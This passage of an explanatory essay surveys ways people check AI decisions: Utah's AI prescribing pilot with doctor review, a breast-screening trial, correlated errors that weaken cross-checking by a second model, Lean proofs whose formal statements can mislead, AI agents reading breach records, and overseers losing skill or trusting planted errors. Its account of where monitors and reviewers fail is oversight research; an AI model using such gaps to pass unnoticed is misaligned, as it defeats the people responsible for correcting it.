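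Utah nevertheless went further in autumn 2026, when it let an app from Nolla Health issue first prescriptions for acne creams (*Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*, ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026). A doctor approves each prescription for the first 100 patients, then reviews those for the next 500 daily, after the app has issued them. The law professor Sara Gerke told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can waive its own rules but not federal ones, so the app might still need the FDA's permission as a medical device. The FDA declined to comment on Doctronic, saying the matter was outside its purview.

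Acne creams and routine renewals are sensible places to start, because doctors can easily tell when the system is wrong. Utah is considering licensing as one of four long-term models, according to the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*.

### Checking results and comparing systems

Utah's reviewers know enough medicine to judge each decision. When nobody does, or there are too many decisions to read, outsiders can look at what happened to the patients. The Swedish MASAI trial did this for breast screening. It randomly assigned more than 105,000 women either to have their X-rays read by two radiologists, as usual, or to a system in which AI software chose which X-rays needed two readers and marked suspicious areas. Over the next two years, 1.55 women per 1,000 in the AI group developed a cancer between screenings, compared with 1.76 in the other group. The difference could be due to chance, but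 the AI group did at least about as well, with 44% fewer readings by radiologists.

As with the streptomycin trial, a health official can understand this result without knowing how the treatment works. But the researchers had to wait two years for it, and a company may have replaced its software by then. The method also needs a clear outcome, which credence goods often lack.

Another method is to give the same case to two AI systems and have a person review only the cases where they disagree. Suppose each system wrongly approves 1 renewal in 20. If their mistakes are independent, both will wrongly approve 1 renewal in 400. If the second system shares half of the first one's mistakes, both will wrongly approve 1 in 40. The person would not see any of these cases, because the systems agree.

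AI models appear to share many mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, a 2025 study of more than 350 models, found that on one set of tests, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If they had picked wrong answers at random on a question with four options, they would have matched a third of the time. More accurate models had more closely correlated errors, even when they came from different companies. By Goldman's arithmetic, checking with another company's model adds some evidence, but less than checking with a fully independent one would, and checking with a second copy of the same model adds almost none.

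### What a machine-checked proof establishes

In mathematics, an outsider can sometimes assess a result without relying on outcomes or agreement. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. At one week per manuscript, checking them all would take a mathematician about 16 years of full-time work. Many came with proofs in Lean, a language in which every step of an argument is computer code. OpenAI warned that the results without formal proofs could contain errors.

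A small program at the core of Lean accepts a proof only if each step follows, by fixed rules, from the axioms or from something already proved. The check is the same whether the author is a person or an AI system, and it doesn't depend on the author's honesty. If the program accepts the proof, and the author has not added an extra assumption, the formal statement follows from the axioms. Readers still have to trust the program, but many people have examined it, and it is far smaller than an AI model.

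However, the formal statement may not mean what its author intended. Suppose an engineer wants to prove that a pump never gives a patient more than the daily limit of a drug. She defines the remaining allowance as the limit minus the dose, and proves that it never falls below zero. If she uses Lean's natural numbers, which have no negative values, a limit of 3 minus a dose of 5 is 0. Her theorem is therefore true of every pump, including one that exceeds the limit.

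Someone who understands the subject therefore has to read the statement and the definitions behind it. This may be far less work than reading the proof, which is the method's great advantage, but it still takes expertise. Mathematicians must also judge whether a result is new or interesting, and whether the accompanying manuscript describes it correctly.

Medicine has few statements of this kind. A proof can show that a pump's software obeys the limit, but not that the limit is right for a particular patient.

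### AI systems that investigate other AI systems

The investigators of the Hugging Face breach had no proof or clear outcome to check, and they had AI agents do much of the reading. According to Mother Jones, the investigators acknowledge in their report that these agents had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, wrote that the agents' work was "often missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand".

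These faults are hard to detect without reading the original, because a wrong summary can sound as confident as a correct one. The investigators also did much of this analysis with OpenAI's models, and a model may share blind spots with the agents it is used to investigate. Still, without agents to help them, the three investigators would have left most of the material unread.

Investigators can estimate how much their AI readers miss by rereading a random sample themselves. If they reread 100 of the roughly 1,300 records that OpenAI shared and found nothing important that the AI readers had overlooked, they could be fairly confident that the AI readers had missed something in at most about 3% of the records, or 39. But one of those 39 might explain the whole incident, so people also need to read the records that look most important, and to choose some of these without the AI readers' help.

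### Whether people keep the skill to check

All these methods need people who know the subject, and using AI may make such people scarcer. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* argues that people keep the skill to supervise an AI system by doing the work the system now does for them. As the system improves, they practise less and become less able to notice when it is wrong. The article is an opinion piece whose evidence comes mostly from flight simulators and AI benchmarks.

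The best-known medical evidence comes from four Polish clinics where doctors began using AI to spot adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. Budzyń and colleagues reported in 2025 that, in colonoscopies done without AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients in the three months before AI arrived and 22.4% in the three months after. Each doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

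Lost skill probably doesn't explain the whole drop. Even with AI, the doctors found adenomas in only about 25% of patients, a smaller share than they had found without it before. The patients may have differed, or the doctors may have been more rushed, since the study counted 795 colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second. The result is a good reason to run a randomised trial, but it is weak evidence that three months of using AI can badly damage an expert's skills.

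Doctors may also fail to use skills they have. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, 44 doctors diagnosed six written cases with advice from ChatGPT available. For half of them, the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three of the cases. Those doctors scored about 73% and the others about 85%, although all 44 had taken a 20-hour course on using AI. A doctor who approves hundreds of correct renewals in a row may be at least as trusting.

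In *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, Laux (2023) assumes that overseers may lack competence or have the wrong incentives. His remedies include limiting overseers' terms and having several of them decide together. The World Economic Forum article suggests regular practice without the AI system, as pilots practise flying without the autopilot. Practice maintains reviewers' skill but doesn't show whether they are paying attention. Utah could test that by adding renewals with known errors to the reviewers' queue and counting how many they catch. Airports already test baggage screeners this way, by adding images of weapons to X-ray scans of ordinary bags.
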